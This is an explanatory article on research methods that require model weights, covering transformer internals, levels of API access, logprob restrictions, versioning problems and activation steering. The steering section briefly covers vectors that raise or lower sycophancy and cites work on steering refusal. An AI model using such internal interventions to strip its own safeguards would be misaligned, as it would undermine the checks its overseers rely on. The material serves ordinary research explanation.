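# Research methods that require access to model weights

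## What are a model's weights, and what does having them allow?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Current models have billions of weights. Some developers publish them, as Meta has done with its Llama models and DeepSeek with R1. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Closed API models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a host controls. Outsiders send a request, by hand or through an API (an interface for programs), and get text back.

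A lot of research only requires sending a model prompts and reading its answers. For example, researchers can measure how often a model gives bad medical advice by asking it questions and grading the answers. Other research reads or changes what happens inside the model. Researchers add a vector to its internal state to change its behaviour (activation steering), train a small set of extra parameters attached to it (an adapter), train a second network on its internal numbers (an auxiliary network), or let two models exchange such numbers instead of sentences (latent communication). They normally use models whose weights they can download, for reasons that follow from how a model processes a prompt.

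### One prompt on its way through a model

One example prompt is "The truth is the", which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) use in *NNsight and NDIF* to demonstrate their research software on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. Like nearly all language models today, Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, a stack of similar layers that gradually changes one vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of text. The sizes below are for this model. Other models differ in size and detail, but the order of the steps is much the same.

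First, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,256 entries. This prompt becomes four tokens, one per word, and the software adds a beginning-of-text token in front of them. The model therefore receives five numbers, each giving a token's position in the vocabulary.

The first weights the model uses are in the embedding table, which holds a row of 4,096 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary, about 525 million weights in all. The model copies out the five rows it needs. The row for "truth" is the same whatever text surrounds it. Each copy becomes its token's initial hidden state, which every later layer will change. Hidden states are one kind of activation, which is any intermediate number or vector that a model computes while processing an input. Processing the prompt leaves the weights unchanged but produces new activations,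 which the computer normally discards once no later step needs them.

Each of the 32 layers has its own weights and makes two additions to every hidden state $h$. Leaving out a rescaling step before each:

$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h)$, and then $h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$

Because the layers add to the vector and never replace it, researchers also call the hidden state at a given point the residual stream.

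Attention is where information moves from one token to another. Three weight matrices turn each hidden state into a query $q = W_Q h$, a key $k = W_K h$ and a value $v = W_V h$. To update the last token, the second "the", the layer multiplies its query with the key of every token so far (its own included), which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, and converts them into shares that add up to one:

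$a_j = \text{softmax}_j\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)$, with the output $\sum_j a_j v_j$

If the key of "truth" matches the query well, its share is large, and much of its value goes into the hidden state of "the". The layer does this in 32 parallel heads, each with its own queries, and another weight matrix merges the results. The matrices are weights, while the queries, keys, values and shares are activations.

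The second addition comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token on its own. Its weights expand the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state into 14,336 intermediate ones, which researchers call neurons, and then compress these back to 4,096. How strongly each neuron responds depends on the prompt, although the weights stay the same.

After the last layer, one more weight matrix turns the final hidden state of the last token into 128,256 scores, one for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the logarithms of these are the logprobs that some APIs return. Strictly speaking, the language model ends here. The next step is decoding, in which other software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov,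 Arnett and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding as a separate component of the system. The new token joins the text, and the computation repeats for the next one.

A model can reuse earlier computation when it processes a new token. Attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones, so the keys and values of the first five tokens stay the same when a sixth is added. Software therefore stores them in a KV cache, which, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains, avoids running a long text through the model repeatedly. The cache consists of activations that are kept longer than most, and it can get big. Llama-3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers per token, or about 130 kilobytes at the usual precision. At the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about as much memory as the weights.

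The user of a text API sees only the one word that the model produces from the five-token prompt. To produce it, the model computes 165 hidden states, counting the embeddings and the output of every layer. These contain 675,840 numbers in total.

### Four operations

According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, research on the internals of trained networks follows one common pattern, in which the researcher inserts code between the model's computational steps. They write that this code may inspect internal representations, intervene on them, collect gradients, modify parameters, or use and train supplementary models. The last use combines the others, which leaves four basic operations.

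Reading activations means copying them while the model runs, for instance the hidden state of "truth" after layer 16. This requires no new mathematics, but the copying code has to run on the machine doing the computation, while it happens. The vector can't be recovered from the text afterwards, because many different hidden states lead to the same next word.

Writing to activations means changing a number partway through the model's computation and letting the remaining layers continue from the changed value. In the demonstration with "The truth is the", the code sets three of the 14,336 neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token, and the model outputs "lie" instead of "truth". Prompts also change activations, but writing to activations lets the researcher set values directly and can produce states that no text would.

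A gradient is the direction and rate at which some chosen output measure changes when weights, activations or inputs change. The measure might be the logprob of "lie" after this prompt. The gradient then gives, for each of eight billion weights or for each number in a hidden state, how much that logprob would rise or fall for a tiny change in the number. To compute it, the software runs the model forwards and keeps the activations, then works back from the output towards the input with the chain rule of calculus. Going back from layer $l+1$ to layer $l$, for an output measure $L$:

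$\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial h_l} = \left(\dfrac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l}\right)^{\top} \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l+1}}$

The term in brackets depends on the layer's weights and on the activations that this input produced in it, so whoever computes the gradient needs both. This also holds when the model is frozen, meaning that its own weights stay fixed and training changes only something attached to it. If the attached part feeds into the model, the gradient has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach it. An auxiliary network that only reads activations requires less, because the gradient can stop at that network's input.

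Updating weights usually follows from the gradient. Training defines a loss $L$, a number that is high when the output is bad, and moves each weight a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers it:

$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial w}$

Fine-tuning repeats this over many examples, on a model that has already been through its main training. For large models, it takes a lot of memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory for full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, at 3.25 terabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes to load it at its original precision. A common way to reduce the memory needed is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the large weight matrices unchanged and trains pairs of thin matrices, whose products the software adds to the large ones. Researchers can also edit weights directly, without any training.

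### Weights are one way to get there

All four operations happen inside the computation, so whoever runs the model can perform them, and anyone else can perform only the ones that party exposes. People in the field tend to shorten this to "you need the weights". That is a good rule of thumb, but researchers without the weights can sometimes perform these operations through access the host provides, and having the weights isn't enough without the means to run the model.

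To use a model's weights, researchers need its tokenizer, its architecture and code to run it, so Michaelov and colleagues include all three in their definition of an open-weight model. Researchers also need enough hardware to run the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that loading Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision takes at least eleven Nvidia H100 processors, at around $25,000 each. A research group that has downloaded such a model but can't afford to run it can't perform any of the four operations. If it instead sends prompts to a company that hosts the model behind an ordinary text API, it can do little more than it could with a closed model.

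Researchers also don't have to hold the weights themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* describes a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that keeps large open-weight models running for many users at once. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python, and the NNsight software converts it into a graph of the requested operations and sends that to the service. The service carries out the operations during the model's computation and returns the values the researcher asked to save. Researchers can read and change the model's internal values, compute gradients and update weights this way, while the model stays on the server. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* does something similar for training. The user writes the loss function and the training loop on a machine without a graphics processor. One command (`forward_backward`) makes the service run the model and compute gradients, and another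 (`optim_step`) changes the weights. Tinker offers only LoRA training, and users can download the result.

Both services host open-weight models, but a developer could offer the same operations on a closed model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that users can run any process they like on the system but can't copy its parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise describe APIs that would give outside evaluators deeper access while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. For now this is mostly a proposal, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that provides its internal states. Even if such access were available, someone with a downloaded copy would have the advantage of not depending on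 a host, because they can keep using the same version and no one can withdraw an operation or decline to offer it.

### From chat window to full release

There are several levels of access between a fully closed model and one that anybody can download. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a table with seven levels. The lowest is the fully closed model, such as Google's Flamingo, which outsiders can't interact with at all. The second is hosted access through one particular application. The table's example is the image generator Midjourney, and an obvious example for language models is ChatGPT in a browser. The third level is an API that lets other programs send requests.

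The table has no separate entry for logprobs, which matter a good deal to researchers. Access to them can depend on the model and its settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave logprobs out of a request unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which they can do with GPT-6 Luna but not GPT-6 Astra. Logprobs come from the last step of the computation, so they give limited but real information about the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can use them to infer architectural details such as the size of the hidden state.

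At the fourth level, users can fine-tune the model through an API. The table's example, GPT-5, is outdated because OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning and will shut GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026. Gemini is now a better example. Google Cloud lets customers tune it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or with reward functions that score the model's outputs. The customer supplies the data or the scoring, and Google computes the gradients, changes the parameters, and gives the customer a new model to send requests to. The customer can change the weights only through the methods Google offers and can't see any of the intermediate numbers.

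The top three levels all include downloadable weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are examples of plain open-weight release. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, also comes with training data and code, but its licence restricts how it can be used. Fully open models include the same materials without such restrictions.

People often call all of these "open source", but for most of them the term is wrong. As Bengio and colleagues point out, most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and open-source software normally has a licence with few conditions. Llama meets neither standard, since Meta supplies code for running the model but not for training it, and the licence is restrictive. Google's *End-to-end guide* to fine-tuning Gemma 4 uses the term "open-source AI", although fine-tuning requires only downloadable weights. Models that come closer to being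 open source include Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, which Michaelov and colleagues single out because their makers also publish the data, the training code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). These additional materials help explain how a model came to be what it is, but none of the four operations requires them.

Levels of access can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, ranks some of them. Access to weights is strictly stronger than access to logprobs, since anyone with the weights can compute the logprobs, and access to logprobs is stronger than plain queries. The paper compares an auditor with plain queries to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component. Fine-tuning doesn't fit this ranking, because a fine-tuning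 API may let users change the weights without seeing any of the model's internals, while logprobs reveal a little about the internals but give no way to change them.

The usual labels of black-box, grey-box and white-box access have a similar weakness, because different papers define them differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* counts fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and fine-tuning with one's own loss function as white-box. They also class viewing activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box. It is safer to ask which operations a given arrangement permits. The table adds the two hosted services to the levels above and omits the fully closed model, which permits none of the listed operations.

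| Access | Example in December 2026 | Read activations | Write activations | Compute gradients | Update weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | ChatGPT in a browser | No | No | No | No |
| Text API | GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | No |
| Text API with logprobs | GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Output probabilities only | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning API | Gemini on Google Cloud | No | No | Host does, unseen by the user | Yes, by the host's methods |
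| Hosted training | Tinker | Not a listed function | Not a listed function | Yes, for the user's own loss | Yes, LoRA only |
| Hosted internals | National Deep Inference Fabric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within an experiment |
| Downloadable weights | DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fully open release | OLMo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

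## What can researchers do through a closed API, and what do they need weights for?

Through a closed API, researchers can perform at most one of the four operations, updating weights, and only where the provider still offers fine-tuning. Otherwise they have to study the model from outside, by choosing the input, sometimes adjusting how the software picks tokens, and analysing the text that comes back. They can do a lot of useful research this way, but how much depends on what the API returns and on whether the model behind it stays the same long enough for someone else to check the result.

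### What closed APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's text interfaces, lists what a request can contain besides the prompt and the name of a model. The temperature $T$, between 0 and 2, divides the model's scores $z$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$p_i = \text{softmax}_i(z / T)$

Raising the temperature makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. Another setting, `top_p`, excludes unlikely tokens. Researchers can also add a bias to the scores of particular tokens, and an extreme bias bans a token or forces the model to use it. The response contains the text, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens it used. Researchers can also request logprobs for each token the model produced and for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

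Most of these options disappear with OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. For GPT-6, OpenAI lets users request logprobs or set temperature and `top_p` only when reasoning is turned off. Users can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol. From GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a researcher gets text and token counts, at sampling settings that OpenAI chooses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* has the same rule, and warns that the original GPT-5 returns an error for requests with these parameters at any reasoning setting.

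Requests that the rule permits can still fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5.2 had started returning server errors on requests for logprobs with reasoning off. Another user could still get logprobs for the tokens the model had chosen, but got errors from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 when requesting two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 returned five. Later in the thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These look like faults rather than a policy change, because the servers sent a generic error instead of the message OpenAI uses for forbidden requests. A researcher planning a study around logprobs should still test the exact model and settings first.

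Google introduced logprobs and then seems to have dropped them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Since then, the forum post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* has reported that logprobs requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro stopped working from one day to the next, with the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model". J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A third post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer Google interface lacks the fields for requesting them. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but the three reports agree and the error message comes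 from Google's servers.

The evidence for Anthropic's Claude is older. Michaelov and colleagues cite a developer's 2024 request that Anthropic add logprobs, which indicates that its API didn't return them then. Researchers who need logprobs from a current Claude model can check Anthropic's reference pages before designing the experiment.

Without logprobs, researchers can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting. If an answer has probability $p$, the standard error after $n$ samples is

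$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$

If a model gives an answer once in 1,000 times, estimating that probability with a standard error one tenth its size takes about 100,000 samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so 100,000 samples of 500 tokens each would cost about $2,500, or half that in batch mode. With downloaded weights, a researcher can compute the exact probability of a given short answer in one run of the model.

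That advantage shrinks if the open-weight model also reasons before answering. The probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ then depends on the reasoning $r$ that the model happens to write:

$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$

A researcher has to sample reasoning texts even with weights, because there are far too many possible texts to sum over. With weights, the researcher can still compute the exact value of $p(a \mid x, r)$ for each sampled text, whereas a closed reasoning model usually provides neither the text nor the value. Turning off reasoning to get logprobs changes what the researcher is measuring, because the model may answer differently without reasoning.

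### Why providers hold information back

Providers have commercial reasons to limit what their APIs return. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) cite intellectual property, competition and revenue in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They expect APIs that return more to be more useful to researchers, but also to expose more of what developers want to keep secret.

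Researchers can, for example, work out the size of the hidden state from the scores that the model's last step produces. In Llama-3.1-8B, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of one matrix. Someone who collected several thousand complete lists could calculate how many of them are linearly independent, which would give the size of the hidden state. Logprobs differ from the scores only by a constant within each list, which adds at most one to the count. An API that returns only 20 logprobs per position makes this much harder, and one that returns none prevents this particular calculation.

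Logprobs would also help competitors with distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher's scores give the student more information per example than text alone, because they show how the teacher scored the other candidate tokens as well as which one it picked. Miller and colleagues call training on these scores white-box distillation and count it among the uses that require weights. OpenAI doesn't explain its rule on logprobs in its guides, so distillation is only a guess at the motive.

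### Three problems for scientific inference

Michaelov and colleagues see three problems in studies of closed models: restricted output, what they call the versioning problem, and what they call the credit assignment problem. They are concerned with claims meant to hold beyond a single experiment, such as that a model is bad at arithmetic or that one model is better at it than another.

**Versioning.** A researcher who reports how a model behaves assumes that the same name will refer to the same model next month. For closed models this may be false. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. They note that neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled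 the June version's shutdown for 23 October. After that date, outsiders can't repeat any part of the comparison through the ordinary API.

The October list also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. OpenAI is due to retire the original GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. That version of GPT-5 is dated 7 August 2025, so researchers will have had about 16 months with it, which is little time for a study, its review and a replication. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for preview models. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity, but a research group can't count on that.

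Dated model versions, which OpenAI calls snapshots, help researchers repeat an experiment on the same model, but only while those versions remain available. The entry for GPT-6 Astra, however, lists one snapshot with no date in its name. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 8 September 2027, a year after launch, as the earliest end-of-life date for the model on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI has also deprecated two features that helped researchers notice or reduce variation. The seed was a number that made repeated requests more likely to return the same answer, without guaranteeing it. The system fingerprint let users see that something in OpenAI's setup had changed.

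A closed provider could mostly solve the versioning problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three. Researchers with weights can solve the problem by saving a copy. They should also record the hardware and software they used, since these affect the output too.

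An API request goes to a system that contains a language model, and other parts of that system can also affect the answer. These may include a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's text), an output filter, a search tool or a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues mention an experiment in which access to a calculator improved a system's arithmetic. Someone who saw only the answers might have credited the language model for the improvement.

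API users can avoid some of this, because OpenAI's interface calls a researcher's own tools only if the request supplies them. Other parts are harder to remove. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2, the verbosity setting, which defaults to medium, works "at the system prompt level". This suggests that OpenAI adds a length instruction even when the researcher has written no system prompt. Sampling can be just as opaque. In the forum thread on logprobs, one user noticed that GPT-5.1 and later models had begun to accept `top_p` but couldn't tell whether OpenAI was applying the value or ignoring it.

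Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable solution at present. A provider could host the language model on its own, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let researchers configure everything around it. Otherwise, if the system's version is stable, researchers can study the whole system as a product and report how well it works, but not why.

**Restricted information.** Text output shows what a model produced and leaves out what it nearly produced. Michaelov and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a woman who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned how objects behave should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Neither word may be its first choice, so reading the completion won't settle the question. The same goes for grammar. The best test compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences,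 one grammatical and one not, where each sentence's logprob is a sum over its tokens:

$\log p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences requires probabilities for text that the researcher wrote. OpenAI's logprobs cover text that the model wrote and at most 20 candidates per position, so they usually can't provide the probabilities needed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered probabilities for tokens of the user's choice since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs. Any API lets researchers ask a model which sentence is grammatical, but this tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar. Earlier studies found that this format favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it could make closed models look better than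 they are.

Asking a model how confident it is raises a similar difficulty, since the number it writes may not match the probability it computed. However, Miller and colleagues describe a study that estimated closed models' confidence from text alone, by prompting them, sampling several answers and combining these. The models tended to be overconfident, but the method wasn't much worse than methods with full access to internals.

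Michaelov and colleagues combine the three problems into a verdict for each kind of research goal.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that others can verify, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is stable | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers also solve credit assignment | Yes |
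| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if they solve all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The last row is hard to dispute, since explaining a mechanism requires looking at it. The third row is stricter than many studies need. If a researcher tests a chatbot's medical advice in December 2026 and states the version and date, the result describes what patients are getting from it that month. Retiring the model a year later doesn't make the finding false, although it prevents anyone from checking it. Michaelov and colleagues accept much of this, and recommend using deployed systems for research on how AI affects people. They object to presenting such a result as a lasting fact about a model, and want reviewers to treat unaddressed problems of this kind as grounds for rejecting a paper.

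### What researchers have used weights for

The framework describes what researchers could do with each kind of model, and Miller and colleagues looked at what they have actually done. They picked eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), mainly by downloads and benchmark performance. For each family, they searched a database of over 260 million scholarly articles for titles or abstracts that named it, and took up to 100 of the most cited papers with at least two citations. They read the resulting papers, about 550 in total, and counted a paper as having done something that required the weights only if they could support this with a quotation from it.

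They found 258 such papers, published between 2019 and 2024. Many fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Adapting a model to a task or subject |
| Examination | 27% | Analysing weights, activations or architecture |
| Compression | 27% | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run |
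| Modification | 16% | Other changes, for example to how attention works |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Further general training on a lot of text |
| Combination | 8% | Joining models or parts of models |
| Hardware tests | 1% | Measuring how a model runs on particular devices |

Researchers use weights to compress models as often as to examine them. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces an eight-billion-weight model from about 16 gigabytes to 4, with some loss of accuracy. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of the network. Nvidia researchers pruned a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion and a Llama 3.1 model from 8 billion to 4 billion, then used distillation to recover performance. Miller and colleagues report that the smaller Mistral beat all models of similar size on common language benchmarks. Users of a closed API can't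 change the size of the model.

Model merging, the most striking form of combination, creates a new model from the weights of existing ones. In the simplest case it takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

$w_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, w_A + (1 - \alpha)\, w_B$

The two models being merged need the same architecture, and they usually descend from the same original model, because otherwise corresponding weights tend to do unrelated things. One group merged a general model with one specialised in biology. After some fine-tuning, the merged models performed about as well on medical benchmarks as GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the best closed models at the time.

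Continued pretraining extends a model's original training, predicting the next token of unlabelled text, and usually updates all or most of the weights. Fine-tuning generally uses a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. The two overlap, so Miller and colleagues mostly used the terms they found in the papers. In their example of continued pretraining, researchers trained Llama 2 on a large collection of medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. This expanded the model's medical knowledge without the expense of training a new model from scratch.

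Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, and all 129 involved prompting. None involved fine-tuning a closed model, although OpenAI already sold that service, so the team searched separately for papers that did. They found eight, all of which used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

Part of this contrast comes from the design of the study. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so the 67% for fine-tuning is a share of research that needed weights. It doesn't show how much research on open-weight models needs them. The study also selected papers by model name, which favours papers about a particular model over those that use it in passing, and by citations, which favours older work. GPT-2 alone accounts for 49 of the 258 papers. The whole sample predates DeepSeek R1 and later open-weight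 reasoning models, so today's shares could be quite different. The list of uses should hold up better than the percentages, since most of them still can't be done through a text API.

### When a closed model is the better choice

Researchers who only want to prompt a model often have good reason to choose a closed one. The best models have mostly been closed since GPT-2, as Miller and colleagues point out, so studying what the best current systems can do usually means testing closed models. A weaker open-weight model's failure at a task is little evidence that AI can't do it, but a single success by a closed model shows that AI can, even if the provider later retires that model.

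Closed models are also much easier to run. At GPT-6 Astra's standard prices, a test of 10,000 questions with 500 input and 1,000 output tokens each would cost about $550, with no hardware to buy or software to set up. The processors needed to load Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision would cost around $275,000. Renting processors is cheaper, and smaller models need far less hardware, but both options require setup skills that many researchers outside computer science don't have.

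Researchers can also do many kinds of work through prompting. In the closed-model papers in the CSET study, they used it to measure performance and bias, label data and generate training examples for other models. One team compared the programming ability of 26 models, open and closed, by running the code each model wrote. Another used GPT-4 to produce a dataset of over a million pieces of feedback on model outputs, which would have taken people far longer. The weights would not have helped much with the main task in either case.

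Michaelov and colleagues advise against choosing a closed model on reported performance alone, because its lead may come partly from search tools, hidden prompts or test questions in its training data. For purely behavioural work, a cheap alternative is to prompt an open-weight model on a commercial host. Researchers don't need their own hardware, some hosts return logprobs, and if a host drops the model, someone else can run the same weights.

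## How does activation steering work?

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs. The weights stay the same, and the prompt can too. Researchers record hidden states as the model processes contrasting texts, then use them to calculate a direction associated with a behaviour, such as flattery or the use of slang. As the model generates text, their code shifts its hidden states along that direction. In its simplest form, the method requires only reading and modifying hidden states.

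### The basic procedure

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, describe a version that later papers often use as a baseline. They start with questions that have two lettered answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. For example, to study whether a model accepts correction from people, they ask whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They make two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending with the other letter.

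They run both copies through the model and record the hidden state at the letter, after one chosen layer. Researchers usually read the last token because, as Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, explain, its activation reflects the whole prompt. The two copies are identical up to the letter, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels most of what they share. For $N$ questions, the steering vector is

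$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$

Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives the same result, so researchers call the method difference in means. Averaging over many questions reduces the influence of any single question. It also removes the difference between the letters A and B, provided each is the target answer about half the time.

To steer the model, the code adds the vector to the hidden state at the same layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

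$h' = h + \alpha v$

A positive strength $\alpha$ increases the behaviour and a negative one reduces it. Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B Chat with a user's suggestion that people should eat only dessert. With a sycophancy vector added at $\alpha = 2$, the model called this a great idea. At $\alpha = -2$, it recommended a balanced diet.

Researchers find the best layer to steer by testing each one. Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer, using 50 questions they hadn't used to build the vector. In the 32-layer model, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect. Hidden states for the two kinds of answer started to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers.

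Researchers can build the contrasting texts from the model's mistakes instead of writing them by hand. Cui and Chen do this by giving the model a multiple-choice test with known answers. If the model answers that the capital of France is London, the positive text is the question followed by "Paris" and the negative text is the question followed by "London".

### An example with three numbers

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers instead of 4,096, and two pairs of texts produce these invented values:

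| Pair | Flattering answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (4, −2, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (3, −1, 0) |

The steering vector is $v = (3, -1, 0)$. The last number, which could represent the topic of the question, is the same within each pair, so it cancels out.

A new prompt produces the hidden state $h = (1, 2, 2)$. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ changes this to $(4, 1, 2)$, which is close to the hidden states of the flattering answers, and $\alpha = -1$ changes it to $(-2, 3, 2)$. The topic number stays at 2 in both cases.

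At $\alpha = 10$ the result is $(31, -8, 2)$. The topic number is still 2, but each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before using it. If that length is 1, the topic number is 0.67 without steering, 0.44 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.06 at $\alpha = 10$. A prompt on another topic might produce $(2, 0, -2)$. Its cosine similarity to $(1, 2, 2)$, which would be 1 if the vectors pointed the same way, is −0.24. After steering both with $\alpha = 10$, the similarity is 0.99, so the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the prompt was.

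Real models also break down when the steering strength is too high. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers within a limited range because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at large ones. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied single numbers in the output of one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat by up to 100,000. As the multiplier grew, the model's next-token probabilities converged on a fixed distribution that depended on which number was multiplied.

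### Other directions and other ways to apply them

Adding a fixed vector ignores how much of the behaviour is already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation, because the behaviour after steering then depends on the starting point as well as on $\alpha$. **Projection** adjusts to the starting point by removing whatever component the hidden state has along the direction:

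$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$

In the example, projection subtracts $0.1v$ from $(1, 2, 2)$ and $1.1v$ from $(4, 1, 1)$, which leaves $(0.7, 2.1, 2)$ and $(0.7, 2.1, 1)$. Neither has a component along $v$. A zero component isn't always neutral, because ordinary text can have a sizeable component along $v$. In that case, researchers can add a fixed amount of $\hat v$ back, which gives every token the same component.

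**Principal component analysis** finds the direction $u$ along which a set of vectors $x_i$, with mean $\bar x$, varies most:

$u = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(u \cdot (x_i - \bar x)\right)^2$

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that applies principal component analysis to hidden states from positive examples and another that applies it to the differences between contrasting examples. The direction of greatest variation may have little to do with the behaviour. In the data of Panickssery and colleagues, hidden states always separated by answer letter, so a principal component could represent A versus B instead. The calculation also doesn't determine whether $u$ or $-u$ increases the behaviour, so researchers have to check.

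Another source of directions is a **linear classifier**, which researchers train on saved hidden states to predict whether a text shows the behaviour:

$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the learned vector $w$ becomes the steering direction. Training the classifier requires no gradients through the language model. However, a direction that is good for recognising a behaviour can be bad for producing it, because the classifier may rely on activation values that correlate with the behaviour but that later layers ignore.

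**ReFT**, short for representation fine-tuning, trains the intervention on its actual effect. With a single direction $r$ of length one, the best-known version, LoReFT, computes

$h' = h + r\,(w \cdot h + b - r \cdot h)$

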